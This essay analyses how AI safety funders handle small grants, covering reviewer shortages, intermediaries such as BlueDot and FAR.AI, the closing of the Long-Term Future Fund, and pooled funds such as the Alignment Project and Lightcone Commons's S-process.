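The hardest recent year for small applicants was probably 2025. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund made 20 grants that year, worth under $1.2 million, after making 100 to 200 a year through 2024. The fund has since closed. Its managers left because they were tired of the legal friction and had other work that seemed more valuable, which may also explain the drop in grants.

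In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing lead doubts that evaluator hours are the biggest obstacle to spending billions well, and puts more weight on the field's ability to notice underrated ideas and act on them. The objection is serious because the lead spent years reviewing small grants. Yet when experienced reviewers leave because their time has become too valuable to spend on small grants, small applicants lose out much as the model predicts.

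Hazell saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed at Coefficient because it had too few grantmakers, and found it especially hard to refuse one mainly for lack of time rather than for a weakness in the proposal. Applicants may not know which reason applied to them. Coefficient planned to give no feedback on most of the short forms submitted to its governance call, so someone rejected for lack of staff time could easily conclude that the idea was bad and drop it.

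Coefficient had hoped to keep that call open indefinitely, but warned that it might have to pause it if it lacked the staff to evaluate applications properly. When it closed the call to free staff for active grantmaking, applicants lost a potential funder and the chance that Coefficient would show their proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists.

The closure probably did less harm to independent researchers than to small institutions, though. Coefficient generally preferred applicants who worked with a think tank or academic lab. It referred people to its career program if they wanted money for independent study or a career change. It discouraged new organizations with broad aims, but was willing to consider one with a single well-defined project. A small policy group seeking $300,000 lost a better chance of funding than any of the three applicants above did. Coefficient expects to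 open more governance calls, but hasn't decided when.

Astral Codex Ten rejected 612 applications in 2025 and told the applicants that many of their ideas were great. It rejected some because reviewers couldn't evaluate the idea deeply enough to feel comfortable funding it, and others because of conflicts of interest, lack of money, or a poor match with its approach to grantmaking. The program didn't break down the rejections by reason, and most of its grants had nothing to do with AI safety, so we can't infer from the total how often a shortage of reviewers kept a good AI safety proposal from being funded.

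The program also didn't use about 100 people who volunteered to evaluate or advise, because no application clearly matched their expertise. After the first round, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* had already mentioned projects that failed because the program couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them. The program seems to have lacked particular kinds of knowledge rather than reviewer hours in general, so hiring ten generalists would probably not have solved the problem.

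Uncertain funding can also cause long waits. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure how much money it would have. One applicant, who had applied at the end of April, wrote that the fund had not answered two emails sent over the previous four months. The fund replied, apologizing for the delay and for missing the emails. Uncertainty about money explains why good grants were on hold, but not why the emails went unanswered, since replying takes little staff time. Even when a funder can't decide any faster, a short message telling applicants that they are waiting for money would help them decide whether to look elsewhere.

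### How many of the rejected projects were good?

A high rejection rate would be less worrying if most of the rejected projects were weak. In grantmaking.ai's July round, the organizers screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91, or about 16%. Most applications were probably rejected because they were weak, or at least because reviewers thought they were.

But the round funded only 33 projects, so at least 58 that reviewers had endorsed got nothing. Reviewers had already looked at these, so more review time wouldn't have helped much. The round spent its entire $1 million budget. Before the results came out, a commenter called Mckiev, who seems to have been one of the organizers, thought there was too much money for the number of great applicants. That view is compatible with so many endorsed projects going unfunded if many of them were good but not great, or if other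 donors had money that never reached them.

The Long-Term Future Fund's borderline cases also suggest that money limited what it could fund. The fund told donors that more money would let it support projects of similar or slightly lower quality. It didn't disclose which of the examples it had funded, and one reader asked whether applicants would have qualified for funding by requesting 10% to 25% less. A smaller request might work for the stipend if the researcher could manage on $50,000, but a longer review wouldn't help.

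New programs have filled much of the gap since 2025. BlueDot alone gave out about $9 million across AI safety and biosecurity in the first ten months of 2026, compared with the $5 million to $6 million a year that the Long-Term Future Fund gave out through 2024. BlueDot made 104 rapid grants in the 17 days to November 1.

Small applicants had severe difficulty getting funding in 2025, but this has eased for those who fit BlueDot's programs. It is probably still harder for groups that need more than a quick grant but less than Coefficient's usual minimum, and for people whose work is too sensitive to describe in a public proposal. Small funders could help by publishing how many applications they receive for each grant size and how many they reject without a full review.

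### What a missed first grant may cost later

Rejecting a small project may do harm that won't show up for years. EA Funds argues that large grants to established organizations depend on earlier small grants that got those organizations started. New organizations take time to grow, so a funder that waits until it has billions to spend may find too few groups able to use the money. EA Funds also cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will disproportionately affect whether the field becomes large enough in time.

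Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives some examples of its regrantors' early grants:

- In August 2023, four people gave the research group Timaeus $143,000 to get started. It later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant.
- In October 2023, the philosopher Rob Long received $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, at a time when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested an Anthropic model for signs relevant to its welfare.
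- Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, received $25,000, enough for six months. He used it to release a software library for studying the inside of language models, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Similarly, Astral Codex Ten funded a reader, Nathan Ashby, to start policy work in Australia in 2021. That work eventually became Good Ancestors Australia, which received another $65,000 in 2025. The blog describes it as one of the country's most influential AI safety organizations.

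Manifund estimated the value of the Timaeus grant by treating it like an early investment in a company. By that measure, its $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. This is an odd measure because a later grant is money that another funder has spent, and the research it pays for may or may not turn out well. Most of Resolution's appeal to Coefficient may also have come from its other people and plans.

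The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, so without Manifund's money the group might have started a few months late or found another way to get through those months. Long needed the money more urgently, since he might otherwise have taken a job. The value of a small first grant depends a lot on what the recipient would have done without it, which funders rarely know.

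These examples are also successes that Manifund picked after the fact. EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing, with occasional big successes making up for the rest. That approach can still be worthwhile, but it means that a handful of success stories is weak evidence about the average grant.

Not every large organization starts with a small grant. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, launched in 2023 with eight people. It already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when Manifund's regrantors contributed $335,000. EA Funds is right that many organizations begin small, but its word "presuppose" is too strong. Well-known founders can often skip that stage, so a lack of small grants mainly excludes unknown founders.

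Studies of academic funding offer a better test because they can compare people who just won a grant with people who just missed one. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) did this for early-career researchers in the Netherlands. Those just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, despite nearly identical review scores. Part of the gap arose because people who missed out applied less often afterward.

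That supports the idea that a first grant leads to later ones, but not that the winners did better work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) made a similar comparison among junior scientists applying to the US National Institutes of Health. Those who narrowly missed funding were more likely to leave the system, but those who stayed later produced more influential papers than the narrow winners. However, a rejected scientist often still has a university post, while an independent researcher living on savings may have no way to stay in the field.

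### Do small grants buy more research?

Even if small grants are sometimes crucial, a funder might do more good by giving the same money to a few strong groups. Fortin and Currie (2013) studied this possibility in *Big Science vs. Little Science* among university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's main funder of natural science and engineering. They compared each researcher's funding with four measures of scientific impact over four years: papers published, total citations, citations to the most-cited paper, and the number of highly cited papers.

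Researchers with more money had more impact, but the relationship was weak. Impact generally rose more slowly than funding, so researchers with large grants had less impact per dollar. Those who also received money from Canada's health research agency were no more productive than those who didn't. An increase in funding did not reliably increase impact.

A later, broader review found the same pattern. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and closely examined 92. Most of the arguments they found favored spreading money more widely, and a substantial part of the empirical work found constant or diminishing returns as grants got larger.

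These findings apply only partly to AI safety. The Canadian researchers already had university salaries and laboratories, so even a small grant could add to work in progress. An independent researcher's first stipend has to cover food and rent, and below some minimum it buys no research. Citation counts also leave out much of what AI safety funders want, such as a test that a company adopts or a law that passes. People who win large grants also differ from those who win small ones, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of the money.

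The studies also measure output per dollar, whereas a funder with too few reviewers cares about output per reviewer hour. If output grew with the square root of a grant's size, a grant four times as large would produce only twice as much, and a $50,000 grant would produce about 4.5 times as much per dollar as a $1 million grant. Even with such steeply diminishing returns, that ratio is far below the 20 times required in the earlier comparison when both grants take equally long to review and unspent money has little value.

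With a ten-hour review, the requirement was five times, and 4.5 comes close. With a two-hour review, the small grant is clearly the better choice, provided the shorter review doesn't let in much weaker projects. The evidence from science therefore gives a busy funder little reason to review small grants through its usual process, but a fairly good reason to find someone who can review them quickly.

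## Passing small grants to intermediaries

A large funder can give one large grant to an intermediary, which reviews applications and distributes the money as small grants. The funder then has to review only the intermediary. Suppose the funder wants to make 100 grants of $50,000. At 40 hours each, its staff would need 4,000 hours to review the successful applications alone. If they accepted one in three, reviewing all 300 applications would take 12,000 hours, a full year of reviewing for the ten-person team in the earlier example. Reviewing one $5 million grant to an intermediary might take 100 hours.

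Someone still has to review the small applications. Delegating is worthwhile if the intermediary's hours are worth less than the large funder's, or if the intermediary needs fewer hours. The table uses the earlier rough figure of $2,500 for an hour at a large funder and an assumed $100 for an hour at the intermediary, whose reviewers would otherwise be working on another small proposal.

| Who reviews the 100 grants | Large funder's hours | Intermediary's hours | Value of the time |
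|---|---|---|---|
| Large funder, 40 hours each | 4,000 | 0 | $10 million |
| Intermediary, 40 hours each | 100 | 4,000 | $650,000 |
| Intermediary, 10 hours each | 100 | 1,000 | $350,000 |

If the large funder reviews the grants itself, the review costs twice as much as the grants. The intermediary can therefore choose considerably worse projects than the funder would and still do more good after review costs. If the funder would pick projects that do four times as much good per dollar as money it keeps, the intermediary's projects only need to do about 2.1 times as much to match them after subtracting the cost of review time.

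The saving depends on how much more an hour is worth at the large funder than at the intermediary. If both were worth about $100, delegating would save nothing unless the intermediary worked faster. The estimate of 100 hours may also be too low, since Manifund's counts implied about 580 staff hours for each grant Coefficient made. But even at 580 hours, the second row would come to only $1.85 million.

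An intermediary may well work faster. EA Funds argues that a fund that already has a system for checks, payments and reports can add a grant with little extra overhead, while a donor acting alone takes on nearly the full overhead every time. An intermediary may also have reviewers whom the large funder can't hire. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical AI safety grants for a year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to recruit. Favaloro added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. An intermediary helps with the shortage of grantmakers, but it helps with the shortage of projects only if it knows of some that the large funder doesn't.

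Delegation also makes figures on grant size harder to interpret. In a large funder's records, $5 million for an intermediary looks like a large grant to an established organization, even if the intermediary divides it among a hundred people the funder doesn't know.

### FAR.AI's $12 million

An intermediary has time for small grants only while it has enough reviewers for its money. In June 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, Open Philanthropy gave the research group FAR.AI $12 million to make grants in technical AI safety. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes the program as support for academics and independent researchers. But FAR.AI considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, citing "limited evaluation capacity". In June 2026, it was still promising public calls for proposals "soon", and it doesn't appear to have opened one since.

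FAR.AI lists four grants without giving their amounts. They fund work on explaining the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs, automated testing of language models, defenses against attacks that strip out a model's safety training, and the ways superhuman systems fail. All four recipients work at universities (Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich), so the list, which may be incomplete, includes no independent researchers.

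The shortage of reviewers that gave Open Philanthropy a reason to delegate also affected FAR.AI, with a similar effect. Screening candidates by nomination takes little time because the nominator already knows the candidate's work, but it excludes anyone who doesn't know a suitable nominator. Open Philanthropy may still have gained from delegating, since FAR.AI's researchers can probably judge a technical proposal better than most grantmakers can.

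Open applications would have required a lot of staff. If FAR.AI split the $12 million into grants of $50,000, it would make 240 of them. If it accepted one in three applications, it would have to review 720. At 40 hours each, that is 28,800 hours, or a year's work for 24 reviewers. At ten hours each, it would need six reviewers. FAR.AI has been hiring for other work, and the expansion plans it published in January 2026, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, don't include grantmaking, which is a reasonable choice for a research organization. A funder that wants an intermediary to accept open applications should probably pay for the reviewers as well as the grants, and choose an organization that wants to employ them.

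### BlueDot's rapid grants

BlueDot Impact, the training organization, has opened its grants to applicants much more widely. Its rapid grants began as a way to pay the expenses of people on its own courses. At first, only current participants and facilitators were eligible, and BlueDot Impact typically would not pay them for their time. Most of the money went on computing and access to AI models, often a few hundred dollars at a time, for people testing models or repeating published safety research.

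By early 2026, BlueDot Impact's rapid grants program had made 77 grants totaling just over $50,000, about $650 each. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and began to fund events and other projects. By late April, the program had made at least 88 grants totaling $91,000, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026), a website that lists funding opportunities. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* now reports 1,362 grants totaling $4.3 million, with a limit of $20,000. BlueDot therefore made nearly 1,300 grants in about seven months, or about six a day.

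BlueDot keeps each review short by asking applicants for little. When it expanded the program, it looked for concrete work in progress, a specific cost holding it up, and a reason to think the work mattered. Only grants above $5,000 might involve a quick call. Grantees get a single payment after any necessary checks, need permission for major changes of plan, and send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

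BlueDot also has information about many applicants that other funders would have to collect. Someone who has finished one of its courses has done weeks of work in front of a facilitator, so part of the review is done before they apply. BlueDot's staff have sometimes approached people who were already doing good work and suggested that they apply. Outsiders can now apply too, but people in BlueDot's community are more likely to succeed. They have the same advantage that established organizations have at renewal, on a much smaller scale, but it is much easier to acquire because anyone can apply to take a course.

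It is too early to know how good the grants are. BlueDot said that it had, if anything, raised its bar as it gained experience, but it had made only 77 grants at the time. A process that worked for grants of a few hundred dollars to familiar people may work less well for $20,000 grants to strangers. Mistakes at this size cost little, though. If half of the $4.3 million achieved nothing, the loss would be less than two average Coefficient grants. Spending 40 hours reviewing each of the 1,362 grants would have taken more than 54,000 hours.

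### Training programs and fiscal sponsors

Training programs let a funder support a group of people with one review. MATS, for example, matches the roughly 100 people in each cohort with experienced researchers as mentors. A funder that reviewed those people individually, at 40 hours each, would need 4,000 hours per cohort. If it funds MATS instead, it only has to review the program, which reviews the applicants itself.

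A research group can do something similar without running a formal program. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $2.4 million for several alignment projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher. The mentor also provides supervision that researchers with personal grants usually lack.

Mentors learn a lot about junior researchers by working with them, and other funders can use that knowledge. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, was a reviewer for the $1 million grantmaking.ai round in July 2026 and had earlier been one of the four people behind Manifund's first grant to Timaeus. But a mentorship program suits only people who can attend on its dates and work on something a mentor wants to supervise. It does little for someone with a weekend project or for founders with their own idea. Many graduates also still need an individual grant afterward, though by then they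 have a reference.

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that lends its legal status to a project that has none. It receives the grant, signs the contracts and makes the payments, while someone else usually decides which projects to fund. MATS started as a fiscally sponsored project of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In the grantmaking.ai round, outside reviewers chose the projects and Manifund paid out the grants, so individuals could apply without a legal entity.

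Passing small grants through a sponsor is useful because the legal and payment work depends little on a grant's size. A sponsor that handles hundreds of small payments a year already has the forms and bank arrangements. Manifund asks donors to its regranting program for 5% toward its running costs, or $2,500 on a $50,000 grant. In return, the funder doesn't have to work out how to pay an individual in another country.

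The sponsor also carries the legal risk, and it can decide to stop sponsoring projects. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, sponsored several projects in effective altruism, including EA Funds, as abergal noted. The British charity's accounts (EV UK, 2023) record that its trustees decided in November 2023 to turn every sponsored project into an independent entity, which they expected to take one to two years, and that they did not intend to sponsor new ones. A project in that position has to find another sponsor or build its own administration, which leaves less time for its actual work.

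### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, one intermediary, the Long-Term Future Fund, handled most small grants in AI safety. When Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and ran three rounds a year. Each round drew about 50 applications and paid out about $450,000. Within three years, the fund was receiving nearly six times as many applications.

The fund's managers worked part-time by design. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for, such as technical research, policy or running an organization. He thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with that work, rarely have deep enough views in any one area to back a promising idea that others overlook, and find it hard to change course because of their past commitments.

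The drawback was that small grants come in large numbers. Parikh accepts that dedicated staff are a great help in getting through them and in working with the people who handle contracts and payments. A part-time manager with a demanding job, even one with good judgment, would struggle to do either.

Parikh also writes that the managers had other opportunities that seemed more valuable than making grants directly. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, the shared application platform. In terms of the earlier model, an hour of reviewer time had become more valuable at the intermediary too, but because of the managers' other work rather than a growing budget. Any fund that recruits reviewers for their success at other work runs a continuing risk of losing their time to it.

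Grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects also caused legal friction. These grants took time, and Parikh noticed that the fund was gradually changing which ones it considered at all, to fit what the Centre for Effective Altruism could comfortably handle. Parikh calls this a reasonable trade for the charity but did not want to keep making it, and believes the other managers felt much the same.

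The need for the fund had also become less obvious. In 2017 few other funders made AI safety grants, but by 2026 several had programs that made many of them.

Parikh announced the closure on August 11, 2026, the same day the successor launched, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The old fund still had about $3.7 million, enough for nearly 90 grants of its average size, but it had made only 20 in 2025. Some of that money may have arrived late or been set aside for particular projects, but the balance suggests that the fund stopped because it lacked willing reviewers, not money. In 2023 it had been short of money rather than reviewers.

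About $2.8 million of the balance was for existing applicants and other projects that the outgoing managers chose, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which has since decided its grants. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new fund. Most applicants still waiting did not have to reapply, because the managers forwarded the applications of those who had agreed to share them.

### The Transformative AI Fund

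Parikh decided against giving EA Funds' new team the old fund's name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and new staff should earn their own reputation. This reasoning shows how much a large funder's review of an intermediary is a review of its staff. In 2023, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the Long-Term Future Fund after examining it, partly because it had high-quality applicants. The successor has inherited much of the old fund's scope but not the recommendation. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the successor as a program that donors can support, but notes that Giving What We Can has not evaluated it yet.

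The Transformative AI Fund replaces part-time managers with full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. When it launched, the fund was hiring a program officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking, and EA Funds was about to appoint someone to run operations for all of its funds. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

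According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new projects can apply at any time. Work on biological and nuclear risks qualifies only if it involves AI. The kinds of grants that caused legal trouble for the old fund are still allowed, and EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism are trying to make them easier to process.

The seed grant of about $1 million is small for a fund with its own staff. It would pay for around 24 grants of the old fund's average size. If two full-time employees cost $300,000 a year (a guess, for illustration), their pay would equal 30% of the seed grant, compared with 6% if the fund had $5 million a year to give away. Because an intermediary has fixed costs, a funder that wants it to have a full-time team should expect to give it several million dollars or find others who will. EA Funds says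 the fund could use several times what it has.

Full-time staff should be able to answer applicants faster. It will take longer to find out whether they also lose touch with the work, as Parikh fears. At the launch, EA Funds would not commit to response times and asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. These are supposed to break grants down by size and subject, assess their impact, and explain a selection of them. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

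### Giving up control

A large funder that delegates grantmaking will pay for some projects it would have refused. This is partly intended, since there is little point in hiring better-informed reviewers and then overruling them. The funder can still limit the purpose of the money, as Open Philanthropy did by restricting FAR.AI's $12 million to technical AI safety. It can also give one year's budget at a time or ask to see the grants afterwards. But approving each grant in advance would bring back most of the work it wanted to avoid.

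Favoritism is harder to guard against. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked what had gone wrong in 2022, when the charitable fund financed by FTX gave individuals, called regrantors, budgets to hand out. Young had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of at least one regrantor who gave money to people they found attractive. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that the major errors were omissions. Chen also doubted that keeping the regrantors' names secret had worked, and noted that Manifund publishes the names of its own.

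Young's stories are second-hand and don't show how common such behavior was. But in a field this small, reviewers will often know the applicants. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expected many recipients of its remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. Knowing the applicants also helps an intermediary review them quickly. If the intermediary published each grant with the reviewer's name and any personal connection to the recipient, the large funder could check for favoritism without repeating the reviews, except where the work has to stay private.

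### Two selections

Delegated money goes through at least two rounds of selection. After its 2023 evaluation, Giving What We Can decided to send half the budget of its Risks and Resilience Fund to the Long-Term Future Fund. For that half, donors were trusting Giving What We Can to choose the reviewers and the Long-Term Future Fund to choose the projects. Either group can make mistakes, and either may charge a fee. Two fees of 5% would take almost 10% of the money.

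That is small compared with the hours in the table above. The mistakes matter more, but a large funder can judge an intermediary by looking at many of its past decisions. It could pick ten of the 100 grants at random, spend four hours on each, and learn within 40 hours whether the intermediary's reasons make sense.

Reviewing a random sample of an intermediary's grants is a good way to find carelessness, but it will often miss the rare big successes that have to justify the rest. If three grants in 100 turn out to be very valuable, a random sample of ten will miss all three about 73% of the time. The funder would see ten mediocre results and might wrongly conclude that the intermediary chooses badly. The funder should judge the sampled grants by whether they were sensible bets when the intermediary made them, and look separately at what the best of the 100 achieved.

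### Growing cautious

Intermediaries can start to behave like the funders they were meant to complement. The Long-Term Future Fund began to avoid grants that its host found difficult, FAR.AI relies on nominations, and Effective Ventures stopped sponsoring new projects. Intermediaries also depend on the large funder to renew their grants, so their staff may favor projects that will look respectable in next year's report. That would bring back the bias toward safe choices that small, independent reviewers are supposed to correct.

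A large funder can reduce some of this caution by paying for legal work where that is the obstacle. A lawyer who costs $150,000 a year and handles 100 grants in that time adds $1,500 to the cost of each, or 3% of a $50,000 grant. Concern about a host charity's reputation is harder to resolve with money. A fund with that problem may need a different host, or a large funder that states in writing that it expects some failures and some odd projects.

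Supporting more than one intermediary also helps. An applicant whom one intermediary finds too strange can try another, and small projects can still apply for funding if one closes. At the figures above, a second 100-hour review would cost the large funder $250,000 worth of time, or 5% of a $5 million budget.

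## Pooled funds and shared review

A pooled fund lets several funders share one application and one review process, so five funders interested in the same applicant need one review instead of five. A large funder can also save time by using an intermediary, which moves the work to people whose hours are worth less. Some pools hire outside reviewers, so their funders save time in both ways.

Sharing a review helps most when a project needs several funders. In the earlier example, the ten-person team with $100 million needed a grant of about $111,000 to justify a 40-hour review of an excellent project. If five such funders each do their own review and split the grant equally, each share has to reach that amount, so the total has to be about $555,000. If they share one review, the total only has to reach about $111,000.

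A $20,000 project rarely needs more than one funder, but its founder will probably apply to several. If five funders each spend ten hours reviewing the application, they spend 50 hours on a decision that a pool could make in ten.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. The fund launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners have since brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund's backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences.

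The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each one on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the ability of the team, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals in depth. Sixty projects got funding, about one in 13 of the original applications but three in five of the shortlist, so most of the detailed work went to projects that succeeded. In Coefficient's careers call, at most two in five second-stage applicants succeeded.

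OpenAI joined after the pool had started work and gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the gift funded more of the projects that had already passed review, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one.

If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, they averaged £450,000 each, and OpenAI's money covered about 12 of them. To find 12 projects through its own call, with the same success rates, OpenAI would have needed to read about 160 applications and examine about 20 in detail. At half an hour per application read and ten hours per detailed review, as assumed earlier for the careers call, that comes to roughly 280 hours, not counting designing and advertising the call.

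An AI company also has a conflict of interest when it chooses who studies the dangers of its own products. Giving through a pool mostly avoids this, although the pool's managers may still hope the company will give again.

On the same assumption, the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects, so the later money nearly doubled the number of grantees. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, Dustin Moskovitz's money seems to have increased the size of grants more than the number of grantees. A new funder probably adds more grantees when a pool has already reviewed more good projects than it can fund.

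The Alignment Project typically gives £50,000 to £1 million, so it isn't aimed at the smallest applicants. The invented researcher's $60,000 stipend would fall just below that range, and the two founders' $87,000 benchmark would fall near the bottom of it. UK AISI's three examples of funded work come from a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, economists at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford. These grantees may be better known than the typical one. UK AISI planned to open applications for a second round in the summer of 2026.

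Two other pools make grants in similar ranges. The AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners, including Jaan Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, selected from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. In the fall of 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures ran the call together and expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Neither funder usually considers many proposals from applicants they don't know, so the call gave applicants a new opportunity, though not for small projects.

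A pool also depends on whoever runs it. The AI Safety Fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the same four AI companies founded, took over. Several of the fund's grants pay for tests of AI models for dangerous behavior, so an association of the companies that build the models now manages money for testing them. The Forum's choices may be fair, but funders who want independent testing should ask in advance who would take over if a pool's manager closed.

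### How the S-process splits a bill

OpenAI left the choice of projects to UK AISI. The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, lets each funder keep that choice while sharing the review. The "S" stands for simulation, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains, because funders can simulate what would happen to their money if they trusted different evaluators. It works roughly as follows:

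1. Each evaluator estimates how much good the first dollars to a project would do, and how quickly that value falls as the project gets more.
2. Each funder decides how much money to put behind one evaluator before another becomes the better choice.
3. Software takes turns spending each evaluator's share, always on the project that the evaluator values most at that point.
4. If several people want to fund the same project, they split the bill.

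*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the post that launched the shared application platform of that name, proposes that funders who want to support the same project pay in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount each wants the project to have. Suppose a project could use $200,000. Funder A, with a $6 million budget, wants it to have $80,000. Funder B, with $3 million, wants it to have $140,000, and Funder C, with $1 million, wants it to have the full $200,000.

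| Part of the grant | Funder A pays | Funder B pays | Funder C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $80,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Next $60,000 | $0 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Last $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $48,000 | $69,000 | $83,000 |

Funder C pays the most despite having the smallest budget, because neither of the other funders wanted the grant to be so large. If the three had not talked and each had sent the amount they thought the project should have, it would have received $420,000. They might also have sent nothing. Lightcone Commons points out that donors prefer to go last, since they can spend their money on other things if someone else pays first.

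The rule doesn't fully remove this temptation. If B pretended to want only $80,000 for the project, the project would still get its $200,000, but B would pay only $24,000 and C would have to cover the other $45,000 of B's share. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the process somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. The risk of being noticed is probably enough to deter a dozen funders who know each other, but it may not be enough among hundreds.

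### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opened the S-process to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. Oliver Habryka launched it in July 2026 through Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and a forerunner, Lightspeed Grants, had already used the S-process software to distribute over $100 million.

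Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the similar AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to give about $2 million. The platform has since settled the round's grants and plans to hold a new round every three months.

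Donors can take part with little work. Habryka suggests about 50 hours for those who want to read applications and choose projects themselves, and about ten for those who want to find evaluators they trust. Donors who bring their own evaluator may need only two or three hours plus an introductory call. A donor with $1 million would therefore allocate about $20,000 per hour of work by choosing projects and $100,000 by choosing evaluators.

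A donor with $100,000 spends the same ten hours as one with $10 million, so part of the cost is still fixed. But it is fixed per donor, not per grant, so a donor can support 50 small projects through one evaluator without spending any more time. This should suit busy new donors from AI companies.

The platform is also easier for individuals than its predecessor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend grants to independent researchers unless they have already found a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone Commons provides a sponsor if the work counts as charitable. Its application has only four required parts: the work, the use of the money, the people involved, and practical details.

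Pooled funds have tended to be slow, because no applicant gets paid until the whole round is finished. A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes about six to eight months. When a commenter calculated that applicants to Lightcone Commons might wait two to five months, Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round. Habryka hopes to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

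A funder can also give trusted people budgets for making immediate grants between funding rounds. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into that person's budget. Acting early therefore doesn't reduce their budget if other evaluators later agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants serve much the same purpose, and most organizations receive the money within a month of approval.

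### More than 200 applications in 30 hours

A pooled fund can run out of time to review applications. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, evaluators had nine minutes or less for each one, and Zvi reports that the process was "clearly breaking down". The rules made evaluators return to every application several times, which achieved little and used up much of the 30 hours they were supposed to spend.

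Part of the review burden in a pooled fund comes from having every evaluator look at every application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned for six evaluators in its main track and three in each of two smaller ones, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. If all twelve spend three minutes skimming each of 200 applications, they use 120 of their 360 hours before investigating any of them. If only three evaluators covered each application, each could spend 36 minutes on it within the same total. A pool saves funders from repeating each other's reviews, but its own evaluators can end up repeating one another's. Some repetition is useful because a second reader catches mistakes, but a twelfth probably adds little.

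The amount of money per evaluator has also grown. In late 2023, six evaluators recommended $11.7 million, or about $2 million each, compared with about $5.3 million each in 2026. If the 2026 evaluators had spent only the expected 30 hours each, they would have directed about $177,000 per hour. Zvi has spent more than 30 hours in every round, sometimes several times more. Even at 100 hours each, the figure would be $53,000 per hour. Coefficient's technical team directed a little over $23,000 per investigator hour in 2025.

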